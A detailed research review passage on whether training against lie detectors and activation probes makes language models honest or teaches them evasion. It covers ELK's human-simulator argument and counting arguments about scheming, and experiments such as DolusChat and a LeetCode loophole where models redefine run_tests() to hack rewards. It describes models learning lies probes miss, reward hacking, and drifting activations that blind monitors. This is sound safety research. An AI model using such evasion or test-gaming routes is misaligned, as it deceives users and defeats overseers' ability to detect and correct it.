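The best-known argument that honesty might be harder to learn comes from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the *predictor*, forecasts what a security camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the right answers.

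Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when someone has fooled the camera so well that a person couldn't tell. If the people who label the training cases ever make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better.

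Christiano and colleagues argue that a penalty on complexity may favor the translator only until the predictor becomes too complex. The translator needs something like a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, which at first seems simpler than the whole model of human reasoning that the simulator needs. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning has a fixed size. If a predictor represented the world as atoms, for example, even counting the people in a room could require a long definition.

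A penalty on computation has a similar problem, though Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising. The translator can reuse the predictor's inferences, while the simulator has to make its own from the video. This saves little computation if the training questions are easy for a person to reason about, because the amount the simulator needs is then fixed too. Harder questions might preserve the translator's advantage, but Christiano and colleagues did not find a training set that guaranteed it.

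The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of that state. A dishonest reporter could still earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose which of the many situations consistent with the video to describe. Its answers would then vary a great deal without becoming more truthful.

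A policy that writes whatever the probe accepts is the probe-reward equivalent of the human simulator. Probes seem to have an advantage over human judges, because a probe might detect that the model represents the diamond as stolen even when the video looks normal. But people can only label cases they understand, so a probe could learn to recognize "a person would call this false" instead of "the model represents this as false". The two might agree on every example used to fit the probe.

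ARC's argument shows that honesty could be harder to learn than undetected deception, not that it usually is. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so one conceivable predictor is enough to count against a proposal. They also compare reporters by description length and computation, which affect policy-gradient training only indirectly. If a model already answers most questions truthfully, the translator's behavior is more frequent at the start of training. That advantage may not extend to questions about the model's own computations, since language models learn mainly by predicting what people write, which is closer to the simulator's task. Whether the gap between translator and simulator grows with model size is an empirical question.

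### Counting the ways to deceive

Another argument that deception is easier to learn is that there are more ways to deceive than to be honest. Carlsmith discusses this argument as it applies to schemers. A non-schemer that does well in training needs a fairly specific goal, such as wanting the thing that training rewards. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, because power helps with most goals. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so according to the *strict counting argument*, training will probably produce a schemer.

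Carlsmith does not accept this inference as it stands, because it treats training as a random pick among all the models that do well. He compares it to guessing where someone will eat by counting restaurants. Knowing that there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one is little help if the person may prefer Mexican food. He also points out that large ratios may not be hard to overcome. If schemers' goals outnumbered the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, but each training step could rule out half the remaining goals, 100 extra steps would offset the ratio.

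He does accept a looser version, which he calls the *hazy counting argument*. If there are many ways a model could become a schemer, scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to rule it out. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed models trained by ordinary methods.

Simplicity could also favor schemers. Many different goals would lead a model to scheme, so the simplest of them could be simpler than a non-schemer's goal. Carlsmith expects the difference to be small, because schemers and non-schemers both need detailed representations of concepts such as honesty and reward. A schemer would be simpler only in how its motivations use those representations.

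Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject counting arguments altogether. They observe that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks memorize their training data and fail on new data, since far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and generalize. In practice, networks usually generalize. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favor one over another. They also doubt that AI systems have inner goals separate from their behavior, but Belrose later explained that the counting argument fails without the indifference principle, whatever one thinks about goals.

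Defenders of counting arguments reply that one should count the algorithms a network might learn, not the functions it might compute, and weight each algorithm by how readily training finds it. This avoids the objection about memorization, but the conclusion then depends on the weights, which people disagree about.

For a policy gradient, the weights are at least partly known. The total probability of the evasive texts under the current policy matters, rather than their number. A thousand wordings with a probability of one in 100,000 each have a combined probability of 1%, and a group of 64 rollouts has a 47% chance of containing at least one. A single wording that rare would still appear about ten times in a million samples. Rarity therefore doesn't keep evasive text out of a long training run, but it does keep the early updates small, which gives frequent honest answers time to take over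 if they earn the same reward.

Carlsmith worries more about a version of the argument that depends on how close other goals are to the model's current one. Once a model understands that it is in training, the easiest way to improve its performance might be to change its goal to the nearest one that earns full reward. If goals that lead to scheming are very common, one of them may be nearby. But earlier training will have left the model with habits that point roughly towards the intended goal, and turning a tangle of such habits into a long-term plan could take many changes. Shenfeld and colleagues' results on KL do not settle whether a scheming goal is nearby, because this kind of closeness concerns the model's motivations and weights. The argument is also less relevant to ordinary cheating on tests, which requires no new goal.

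### When honest success is rare

The lower-bar argument depends on the model having an honest way to earn the reward, and on a hard task it may have almost none. Suppose one sample in a thousand is an honest solution and one in a hundred is an undetected cheat. Of the policies that always succeed, the one closest to the starting model deceives about 91% of the time. Training also reinforces the cheats ten times as strongly as the solutions, because the model samples them ten times as often.

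Most of the model's honest answers on such a task are admissions that it has failed. These are easy to give, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives them no task reward, so the analogy with confessions fails here. A developer could give partial credit for an honest admission, but that risks teaching the model to give up. Barak and colleagues avoid this risk by scoring the confession separately, so the model loses no task reward by telling the truth afterwards.

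Real probe penalties also produce graded rewards rather than a simple pass or fail, so an undetected cheat and an honest solution seldom earn exactly the same. With a KL penalty of weight β on each response, the policy with the best trade-off between reward and closeness gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), where π₀ is the starting model. The odds of undetected deception against honest success are then

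(D / H) · exp(Δ / β),

where D and H are their probabilities under the starting model, and Δ is the reward for undetected deception minus the reward for honest success. The table shows some examples, assuming that all other responses earn too little to keep a noticeable share.

| Honest success at start | Undetected deception at start | Reward gap Δ | KL weight β | Undetected deception after training |
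|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 0 | 0.05 | 3% |
| 30% | 1% | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| 30% | 1% | +0.1 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 30% | 1% | +0.1 | 0.02 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 1% | −0.1 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 1% | −0.3 | 0.05 | 2% |

The optimists' conclusion follows if the starting model succeeds honestly much more often than it deceives undetected, and the probe scores honest answers no higher than any deceptive text the model samples. A larger probe penalty then makes Δ more negative, which can compensate for a hard task, as in the last row. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that stronger probe and KL penalties together made honest outcomes more likely.

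The pessimists' conclusion follows when honest success is rare and the probe penalty is too weak to make up for it, or when some evasive text scores lower on the probe than honest text does. In the second case, Δ is positive if the task rewards are equal, and a larger probe penalty increases it. A stronger KL penalty reduces the effect of Δ, but a penalty strong enough to cancel it may also keep the model from learning the task. Without any KL penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-reward text, however rare that text was at the start. Training may never reach that policy if the model never samples the text.

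## Training experiments in which a detector shaped the reward

Researchers have tested the arguments about honesty and evasion mainly by using a lie detector to label the training data or by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a probe flags a response.

### A lie detector that labels the data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) imagine a developer that can't afford to check every answer carefully. Its cheap labellers prefer convincing lies to the truth because they don't notice the lies, but its expensive labellers always do. The developer trains a lie detector on a small set of carefully checked answers, runs it on the rest, and sends the flagged answers to the expensive labellers. The cheap labellers still approve the lies that the detector misses.

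To simulate this, Cundy and Gleave had other language models write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. Each contains background facts, a user's question about them, and two possible answers. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One answer admits the incident and the other denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it, so the researchers always knew which answer was the lie.

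Their detector was a logistic regression that read the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, at the last token of each answer. They fitted it to 5% of the data. By moving its threshold, they could vary its true positive rate, the share of lies it flags, from about 35% to 99.8%. Higher rates came with more false alarms, and catching over 99% of lies meant flagging more than 10% of honest answers.

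The detector affected training only through the labels. Cundy and Gleave gave an undetected lie a value of 2, the truth a value of 1 and a detected lie a value of −1. A simulated labeller then chose between the two answers in each pair, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each answer's value. By this formula, the labeller picks an undetected lie over the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie over the truth 12% of the time, although the paper states 5% for the detected lie. These values make the test harder than the sorting task, because the best possible policy is to lie in ways that the detector misses. In the sorting task, an undetected cheat and an honest solution earned the same task reward.

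After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained models in two ways. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, using only the answers already in the dataset. GRPO has the model sample new answers during training, and each one needs a score. They therefore trained a *reward model*, a separate network that predicts from an answer's text how much the labellers would like it. The model being trained sampled eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them.

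### How detector accuracy affected lying

The model trained with GRPO lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. A model trained with DPO and a detector that caught 82% of lies lied in 15% of its answers. Each lie rate comes from 100 test prompts, with GPT-4o judging which answers were lies. It agreed with human judges 91% of the time, so differences of a few points mean little.

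Across many such runs, the GRPO models changed abruptly, lying in more than 85% of their answers once the true positive rate fell below about 70%. The DPO models' rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic true positive rates. Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of model size.

The GRPO models must have learned which lies the detector misses, because lying indiscriminately would have earned less reward than telling the truth. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t, which exceeds the reward for honesty only when t is below one third. At a true positive rate of 57%, such a model would earn 0.29, compared with 1 for an honest one. Cundy and Gleave also checked this directly by running the training detector on the GRPO models' answers, and it missed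 almost all of the lies.

The original Llama model already lied in about 22% of its answers, typically when the lie was harmless or the background facts described outsiders forcing the assistant to lie. GRPO therefore only had to find a kind of deception that the detector misses.

A lower threshold could still have caught the lies. Almost all of them scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above honest answers. The labels depended only on which side of the threshold an answer fell, so training did not favor lowering scores further once they were below it. A penalty proportional to the probe's score would keep rewarding lower scores, and might make lies harder to distinguish from honest answers.

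Cundy and Gleave also tried a scheme without expensive review, in which every flagged answer received a reward of −1 even if it was true. In preliminary runs, GRPO produced mostly honest models when the detector caught 80–90% of lies, but lying increased again when it caught more than 90%. They suspect that false alarms caused the increase, because these punish honest answers and give the reward model extra examples of what the detector flags. A higher true positive rate may therefore increase lying if it comes from lowering the detector's threshold.

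### The KL penalty

The strength of the KL penalty mattered most with a mediocre detector. When the detector's true positive rate was about 70%, GRPO models trained with a KL coefficient β below 0.05 gave undetected lies about 90% of the time. Lying decreased steadily as β increased. At the lowest values of β, the answers also became degenerate, and with β = 0.001 every answer followed the same template.

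This fits the earlier formula, which multiplies the odds of undetected deception by exp(Δ/β). If the reward model had reproduced the full gap (Δ = 1) between an undetected lie and the truth, this factor would be about 490 million at β = 0.05 and about 7 at β = 0.5.

With a detector that caught about 90% of lies, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave think the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. Honesty that depends on this is less secure than honesty that comes from a strong KL penalty, because a dataset of 60,000 lies still contains about 6,000 undetected ones, which might be enough for a better reward model to learn from. A more accurate reward model did make GRPO models deceptive at some true positive rates where they had otherwise been honest.

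For DPO, changing β had no significant effect. Cundy and Gleave recommend strong regularization towards an honest model, but they doubt that developers of the largest models would accept it, since reasoning models are trained with ever smaller values of β.

### Whether sampling explains the gap between GRPO and DPO

GRPO is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from answers that the current model samples. DPO as used here is *off-policy*, meaning it learns from a fixed set of answers. Cundy and Gleave attribute the gap in lying mainly to this difference. A GRPO model tries several answers to the same question and gets a score for each, so it can learn which wordings score well. A DPO model sees one pair of answers per question and has trouble separating the features that fooled the detector from everything else in the answer.

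The DPO results are consistent with this explanation. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, the simulated labeller prefers the lie in about 23% of pairs. The DPO model lied in 15% of its answers, which is not far from that rate. It seems to have learned roughly how often the labeller prefers lies, but not which lies the labeller prefers.

GRPO and DPO also differed in ways other than sampling. Only GRPO used a reward model, which learns a general rule from the labels and can apply it to any new answer. Both methods began with the same labels, as Cundy and Gleave point out, so GRPO had no extra information about the detector, but its reward model may have extracted more from those labels than DPO did. GRPO also had a different learning rate and a small bonus for varied output.

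Cundy and Gleave's experiment shows that GRPO with a reward model is riskier than DPO in this setting, but it doesn't isolate exploration through repeated sampling as the reason. A cleaner test would have the fine-tuned model sample a set of answers once, score them with the same reward model, and train with DPO on the resulting pairs. If the model remained mostly honest, repeated sampling would be the likely cause of the gap, but if it lied as much as the GRPO models, the likely cause would be the reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues used controls of this type to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but Cundy and Gleave did not run one.

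The result can be consistent with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that on-policy training keeps a model close to its starting point, because that finding concerned models that performed about equally well on the new task. In DolusChat the most rewarded answers are undetected lies, so a method that is better at finding high reward will move the model further from honesty. DPO may be safer partly because it optimizes less strongly. If so, a developer who chose it to avoid evasion might also get less of the behavior they wanted.

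### Evasion through text alone

In these runs, the detector used the original model's activations on answers written before training, and the reward model took only text as input. None of the runs used a live probe. As with a frozen-copy probe, changed activations alone could not have raised the reward. The same applies to the hallucination training at the company Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues used probe rewards.

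Cundy and Gleave's results therefore concern evasive text and do not settle whether a probe reward changes activations. They do show that unchanged activations would be little reassurance, since a model that lied in 93% of its answers, with almost every lie undetected, evaded the detector through its choice of words alone.

### A coding task with a loophole

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) applied a probe penalty during GRPO in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on LeetCode programming puzzles. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. The grading program had an unannounced flaw that let the model replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests() in its answer. An answer earned 3 points for passing either the real tests or its own, and 0.5 points for correct formatting.

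*Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw like this instead of doing the task. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones. After 200 training steps with no countermeasure, models hacked on 79% of test problems. They solved another 14% correctly but still replaced the tests. Models trained without the loophole hacked about 0% of the time.

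For the penalty, the researchers trained a probe, a logistic regression on layer 34 activations, using a mixture of hacks and ordinary answers to held-out problems. Models that had already learned to hack generated the hacks, but the activations came from running the original model on them. During training, any response that the probe flagged lost 3 points, which cancelled the reward for passing. No gradient passed through the probe.

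All three runs with this penalty ended with about 0% hacking. Each run produced at most 3 hacks and 10 failed or unnecessary attempts. The researchers compared the probe with simulated detectors, which they made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, hacking averaged 15%, because one of the three runs learned to hack. The probe seemed to prevent hacking better, even though it was only about 80% accurate during training. The researchers suggest that it may have detected precursors of hacking.

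At least part of this has a simpler explanation. A run of 200 steps with 256 responses each contains 51,200 responses, and so few of them were hacks that almost all of the probe's errors must have been false alarms on ordinary answers. Its 80% accuracy is therefore almost no help in estimating how many hacks it would catch, whereas the 90%-accurate simulated detector missed one hack in ten by design. A detector used as a penalty can suppress hacking despite many false alarms, as long as it catches nearly all the hacks.

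The researchers do not specify which model's activations the probe read during training. They say the program would run faster if it computed activations while generating the responses. Only the policy generates responses, so this suggests a live probe, one that reads the policy's activations as it trains. They used a live probe in their longer follow-up study. Even if this one was also live, the experiment provides little evidence about whether training alters activations to conceal hacks, because the models produced almost no hacks.

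### The runs that failed

In the failed run with the 90%-accurate detector, a few unflagged hacks received full reward at around step 50. By step 100, hacks made up about 20% of responses. A flagged hack received 0.5 and an unflagged one 3.5, so the average reward for a hack was 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. That was more than the 0.5 usually given for an incorrect honest answer, which was the most common alternative at the start because the model solved only about 20% of the training problems. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average for hacks to −0.1, but it would also have penalized honest responses flagged by mistake more heavily.

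Other runs used *screening*, which drops flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them. One of the three screening runs with the probe learned to hack. The probe's accuracy fell early in that run, until it was flagging over half of all responses. This left a much smaller batch, in which the few hacks the probe missed had a large influence. Even when the probe catches a hack, screening only keeps it from being reinforced and gives the model no reason to avoid it.

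Hacking did not consistently fall as detector accuracy rose. Across all detectors, only one penalty run ended above 20% hacking, and it used the 90%-accurate simulated detector. The 70%-accurate version did better, even though hacking should have earned more reward with it. Three runs per setting are too few to distinguish an effect of accuracy from chance differences in when a run first reinforces hacking. In the runs where the model learned to hack, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. This suggests evasion, but the researchers consider the runs too few for a firm conclusion.

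### How sampling finds a rare behavior

Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses. Each training step uses a batch of 256 responses, 16 for each of 16 prompts. At the starting rate, a step would contain 0.23 hacks or attempts on average, and 80 steps would contain about 18. Any given step would have about a one-in-five chance of containing at least one, and the first 20 steps together would have a 99% chance.

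Unpenalized models took 80 to 100 steps before hacks outnumbered correct answers. Most of those steps must have gone into reinforcing the hack, since the model would usually have sampled one much earlier. The 0.09% also includes failed attempts, which earn no extra reward, so somewhat fewer hacks were rewarded than these figures suggest.

GRPO reinforces a success more strongly when fewer responses in its group succeed. In a group of 16, a response that passes by hacking has an advantage of about +3.9 if the other 15 fail, but only +1 if seven of them pass honestly. GRPO therefore reinforces hacks most strongly on problems that the model can't yet solve.

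This shows that GRPO can find a loophole that the starting model exploits about once in 1,100 responses, but not that GRPO can evade a probe, because the models without a penalty had no probe to evade. Evading a probe requires a hack that the probe misses, and such hacks could be far rarer. The table gives the same calculation for probes with different true positive rates, assuming that the hacks sampled at the start are as easy to detect as those used to test the probe.

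| Share of hacks the probe catches | Undetected hacks per step | Undetected hacks in 80 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no probe) | 0.23 | 18 |
| 51% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 92% | 0.018 | 1.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The table assumes that hacking stays as rare as it was at the start. If hacks spread to 20% of responses, as in the failed run, even a probe that catches 99.9% of them would miss one about every 20 steps. A penalty that stops hacks from spreading also removes the samples from which the model could learn evasion, which is much easier to find once hacks spread. This could help explain why most runs either eliminated hacking or ended with a lot of it.

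It also means that the starting model's sampling rates don't set a fixed limit on what training can reach. A hack that also evades the probe might never appear in a million samples from the starting model, yet appear often once ordinary hacks are common. But each stage has to earn reward for training to reach the next. The loophole experiment doesn't test a behavior that the starting model never produces, so it can't show how far training can get through such stages.

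Rare hacks can be hard to reinforce. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that these models tend not to transfer hacking from one problem to another. In the LeetCode task, the same trick worked on every problem, so every successful hack reinforced the same behavior.

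### A longer test with a live probe

A broader probe did not reproduce the low hacking rate in *Steering RL Training*. The follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), used the same model and a similar coding task, but ran each setting ten times for 400 steps. The probe read the activations of the model in training. For most runs, the researchers fitted it to general examples of deception and related behavior instead of hacks from the task, as a developer might if they didn't know in advance what the hack would be. In most of the runs with a penalty from this probe, the model still learned to hack.

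The probe's low accuracy explains much of the failure. At the chosen threshold, it caught only 51% of hacks and flagged nearly 10% of other responses. With a penalty of 3 points, the average reward for a successful hack is 3.5 − 3d, where d is the share of hacks the detector flags. The average reward for an honest attempt is 0.5 + 3s − 3f, where s is the chance of solving the problem and f is the share of honest answers the detector flags. The next table sets s to 20%, the model's starting success rate.

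| Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 3.50 | 1.10 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probe fitted to general deception | 51% | 10% | 1.97 | 0.81 |
| Probe fitted to hacks from the task | 92% | about 5% | 0.74 | 0.95 |

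With the general probe, hacking earns more than twice as much reward as an honest attempt, even if the model doesn't learn to evade the probe. With the probe fitted to hacks from the task, honest attempts earn more than hacks, and this probe suppressed hacking in every setting where Wong and colleagues tried it. They used it with an easier set of problems, on which the model started with a 38% success rate, so honest attempts earned a reward of about 1.5. The probe caught the one hack that the researchers already knew about, which doesn't prove that it withstands evasion in general.

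A detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as probes and language-model judges of the same or higher accuracy. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of the errors. A simulated detector makes mistakes at random, so no wording gets past it more often than any other, whereas a real detector tends to miss the same kinds of response repeatedly, and training can make those more common. Cundy and Gleave's detector had this weakness, and GRPO training led the model to tell the lies that the detector missed.

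The probe penalties also made the models' activations drift. This happened after the models had started evading the probe through their text, when hacking was already common. Wong and colleagues measured drift by comparing the probe's score on the trained model's activations with its score on the original model's activations for the same text. The average drift with the general probe was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that an ordinary reward penalty, with no gradient through the probe, is enough for a model to learn to evade a probe by changing its representations.

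The order of events fits the account in which reward first selects among texts, but it doesn't show what caused the later drift. Training on thousands of hacks might change how a model represents them even without a probe. The result from models trained with screening counts against that explanation, because they also learned to hack, by producing text that the probe missed, and their activations did not drift. However, screening also removed every flagged hack from the update, so these models learned from different text.

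Activations could drift even when hacking was suppressed. Wong and colleagues had fitted the task-specific probe to hacks from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, they found no drift. In seven runs with the problems in a different order, the drift averaged −0.32. Hacking stayed suppressed in both sets of runs, so the rate of hacking alone would not have revealed the drift.

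### Stronger penalties and easier problems

Wong and colleagues tried penalties of half, equal to and twice the reward for a correct solution. Increasing the penalty reduced hacking, though small or infrequent penalties did not stop it. But when they doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers that made no real attempt at the problem but received a low probe score. The penalty had become nearly as large as the reward for solving the problem, so avoiding a high probe score was the easiest way for the model to increase its reward. The KL coefficient of 0.001 was too small to prevent this.

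Wong and colleagues also tested the same kind of probe on two other tasks, with mixed results. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. A standard probe penalty did not reduce hacking, but combining a lower threshold, easier problems and screening reduced it to the level of models trained without the loophole. In the other, the model wrote short biographies and could earn extra reward by inventing details. The probe had caught 68% of false details in the data used to train it, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during the model's training. The same changes reduced hacking by only 9 percentage points.

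Easier problems also reduced hacking when there was no detector. On the coding task, all ten unpenalized runs learned to hack when the model could solve 20% of problems at the start, and six in ten still did when it could solve 49%. On the easier problems, hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Hacking rates changed little when Wong and colleagues extended these runs to 800 steps, so the easier problems had not merely delayed it. This supports the argument that a model learns honesty more easily when it already succeeds honestly fairly often.

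## Measurements of what changed inside the models

A probe's score can fall during training because the model writes different text, because it encodes the same text differently, or both. To separate these changes, researchers run identical text through the original and trained models. They also compare the old probe with a newly fitted one, and compare training runs with and without the probe reward.

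### Separating new text from a new encoding

Suppose a probe gives the original model's cheating responses an average score of 0.90 and the trained model's an average of 0.20. Running both sets of responses through both models produces four averages, shown here with invented numbers.

| | Original model's activations | Trained model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's responses | 0.90 | 0.60 |
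| Trained model's responses | 0.40 | 0.20 |

On the original model's activations, the new wording alone lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40. The further fall to 0.20 must come from a change in encoding, because the text is the same. On the trained model's responses, the change in encoding therefore accounts for 0.20 of the total fall of 0.70, or 29%. On the original model's responses, it lowers the score by 0.30, or 43% of the total. The trained model's responses are more relevant to safety, since they may contain kinds of deception that the original model never wrote.

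This comparison shows whether the encoding changed, but not why or how much the change harms detection. If the probe's scores drop equally for honest and deceptive responses, the AUC stays the same, because it measures only how well the probe ranks deceptive responses above honest ones. AUC can therefore show little damage where average scores show a lot.

If a probe fitted before the reinforcement learning fails on the trained model, but a new probe fitted to the trained model's activations on the same labelled text succeeds, the information is still there in a different form. If the new probe also fails, the information may be gone, which is how *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) interprets such a failure in its own experiments.

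A linear probe can also fail because the model has come to encode the information nonlinearly. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an image model while erasing linearly decodable information about each picture's background at one layer. A refitted linear probe at that layer had an AUC of only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could recover the background again.

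A successful new probe also offers limited reassurance, because fitting one requires labelled examples of the behavior, and a developer who doesn't know what kind of deception has emerged can't easily collect them.

Neither comparison shows whether the probe reward caused the change, since ordinary reinforcement learning also alters activations. Isolating the probe reward's effect requires a second run without it. Even then, the two models may write very different text during training, which could explain a difference in drift. The best comparison run would therefore cheat about as often as the penalized one.

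### Drift without a probe reward

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models to write Python functions and let them see the test that would score each one. A penalty on length made returning the stored answer the most rewarding strategy. According to a 2026 review of research on training against model internals, the AUC of general deception probes fitted to examples from outside the coding task fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, although no probe had contributed to the reward. At an AUC of 0.38, a probe usually gives an honest response a higher deception score than a deceptive one.

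A new probe fitted to examples from the coding task still had an AUC of 1.00. The trained models therefore encoded stored answers differently from real solutions, but no longer in the way they encoded other kinds of deception. Some of the general probes that failed had been fitted after training, so the failure was not just a shift in the deception direction that refitting a general probe could correct.

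The models' stated opinions changed too. The share of their responses that endorsed returning stored answers as acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. If a model has come to treat this cheat as normal programming, a deception probe may give it a low score even though nothing selected for evasion and the user still receives a function that doesn't work. A probe used in the training reward would then stop penalizing the cheat, so training could begin to reinforce a drift that started by accident.

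Other measurements of training without a probe reward found much less drift, or none:

- *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared several open models with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, their activations were almost identical, and the AUC of a probe fitted to the original model changed by at most 0.002. The researchers warn that these models had barely changed, so they say nothing about reinforcement learning in general.
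- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through GRPO on a coding reward. The score of a probe fitted before training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The rest could mean that some information had disappeared or that a linear probe could no longer read it.

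The property a probe detects may matter as much as how much the model has changed. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used GRPO on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They rewarded the model for claiming that it did, even without a valid proof. When this brought more reward than honest attempts, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to make the claim almost every time. On the simpler puzzles, a linear probe fitted before training could still identify from the activations which conclusions followed.

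That probe detected a fact about the puzzle, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues' general probes detected whether a response was deceptive. A model can stop encoding an answer as deceptive while still encoding the fact that makes it false. An auditor could then catch the false answer by comparing it with the encoded fact, but only if a probe for that fact exists.

Probes may also drift more in late layers, at least during mathematics training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked changes during such training with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break activations down into a small number of active features. The researchers fitted one autoencoder to the pooled activations of all the checkpoints, which kept each feature's direction fixed and let them compare its strength over time. The largest changes were in the late layers and mainly concerned formatting,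 such as step breaks and markers for the final answer.

### Adding the probe to the reward

Taufeeque and colleagues found no more drift with a probe penalty than without one. This result follows from the policy-gradient argument if the penalty doesn't much change which texts the model learns from. This comparison is the most relevant to the dispute because both runs include whatever drift ordinary training causes.

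Fel and colleagues measured how much difference it makes to keep the gradient out of the probe. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on an arithmetic game in which the model has to reach a target number and must not open a file containing it. With an ordinary GRPO reward, the model soon opened the file in every attempt. It could have earned just as much honestly, because the target was always the lowest value in a range given in the prompt. All the probe penalties nearly eliminated cheating, with or without a gradient through the probe, and the models then solved 96–98% of problems honestly.

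The researchers then ran responses saved from the original model through each trained model, so the text was identical. A second experiment trained Mistral and Llama models to avoid harmful answers, with a score from the activations as the only reward, plus a KL penalty. For that experiment, the identical text was a fixed set of 1,000 held-out answers from an existing dataset. The table compares the original probes' performance. For the arithmetic game, it shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on forbidden and permitted actions. Guessing would score 0.5.

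| Experiment | Measure | Original probe before training | Original probe, no gradient through score | Original probe, gradient through score | New probe after gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic game | Balanced accuracy | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmful answers | AUC | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |

In both experiments, the old probe became much less reliable when the gradient passed through it, but only slightly less reliable when it didn't. After a harmfulness run with no harm penalty, the old probe's AUC was still 0.87, so using the probe as a policy-gradient reward lowered its AUC by at most about 0.03. Each setting was run only once, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

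The loss of 8 to 11 points in the arithmetic game is larger. It also occurred in runs that computed the penalty from a separate, frozen model, where changes in the policy's activations could not have affected the reward. Ordinary drift is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the loss. Balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold, so some of the loss may also come from scores shifting together without changing their ranking.

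Fel and colleagues also isolated the effect of the gradient. They started with a harmfulness loss that used the frozen original model and influenced the policy only through its token probabilities. Adding a penalty whose gradient ran through the policy's own activations lowered the old probe's AUC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Because most of the set-up stayed the same, this is strong evidence that training through the activations damages a probe more than training through token probabilities alone.

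*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from a separate group, reports a similar failure when backpropagating through probes that detected harmful or dishonest responses. When researchers left the probes unchanged during training, the models' activations moved across the probes' boundaries and the models kept behaving badly. When they kept updating the probes, behavior improved, and newly trained probes could still detect both properties afterwards. A model can evidently evade one linear probe without hiding the concept from every linear probe.

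In one of Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs with the frozen-copy reward, the difference between the average harmful and average safe activation rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUC of 0.84. The averages can move apart along new directions while the feature the probe detects remains in place, so the angle alone is weak evidence of whether a probe still works.

Wong and colleagues found drift with a live-probe penalty but not with screening, which is the clearest evidence against these results. However, they tracked average scores, while Taufeeque and colleagues used AUC. A run without any probe that hacked as often as the penalized runs would show more clearly whether the penalty contributed to the drift.

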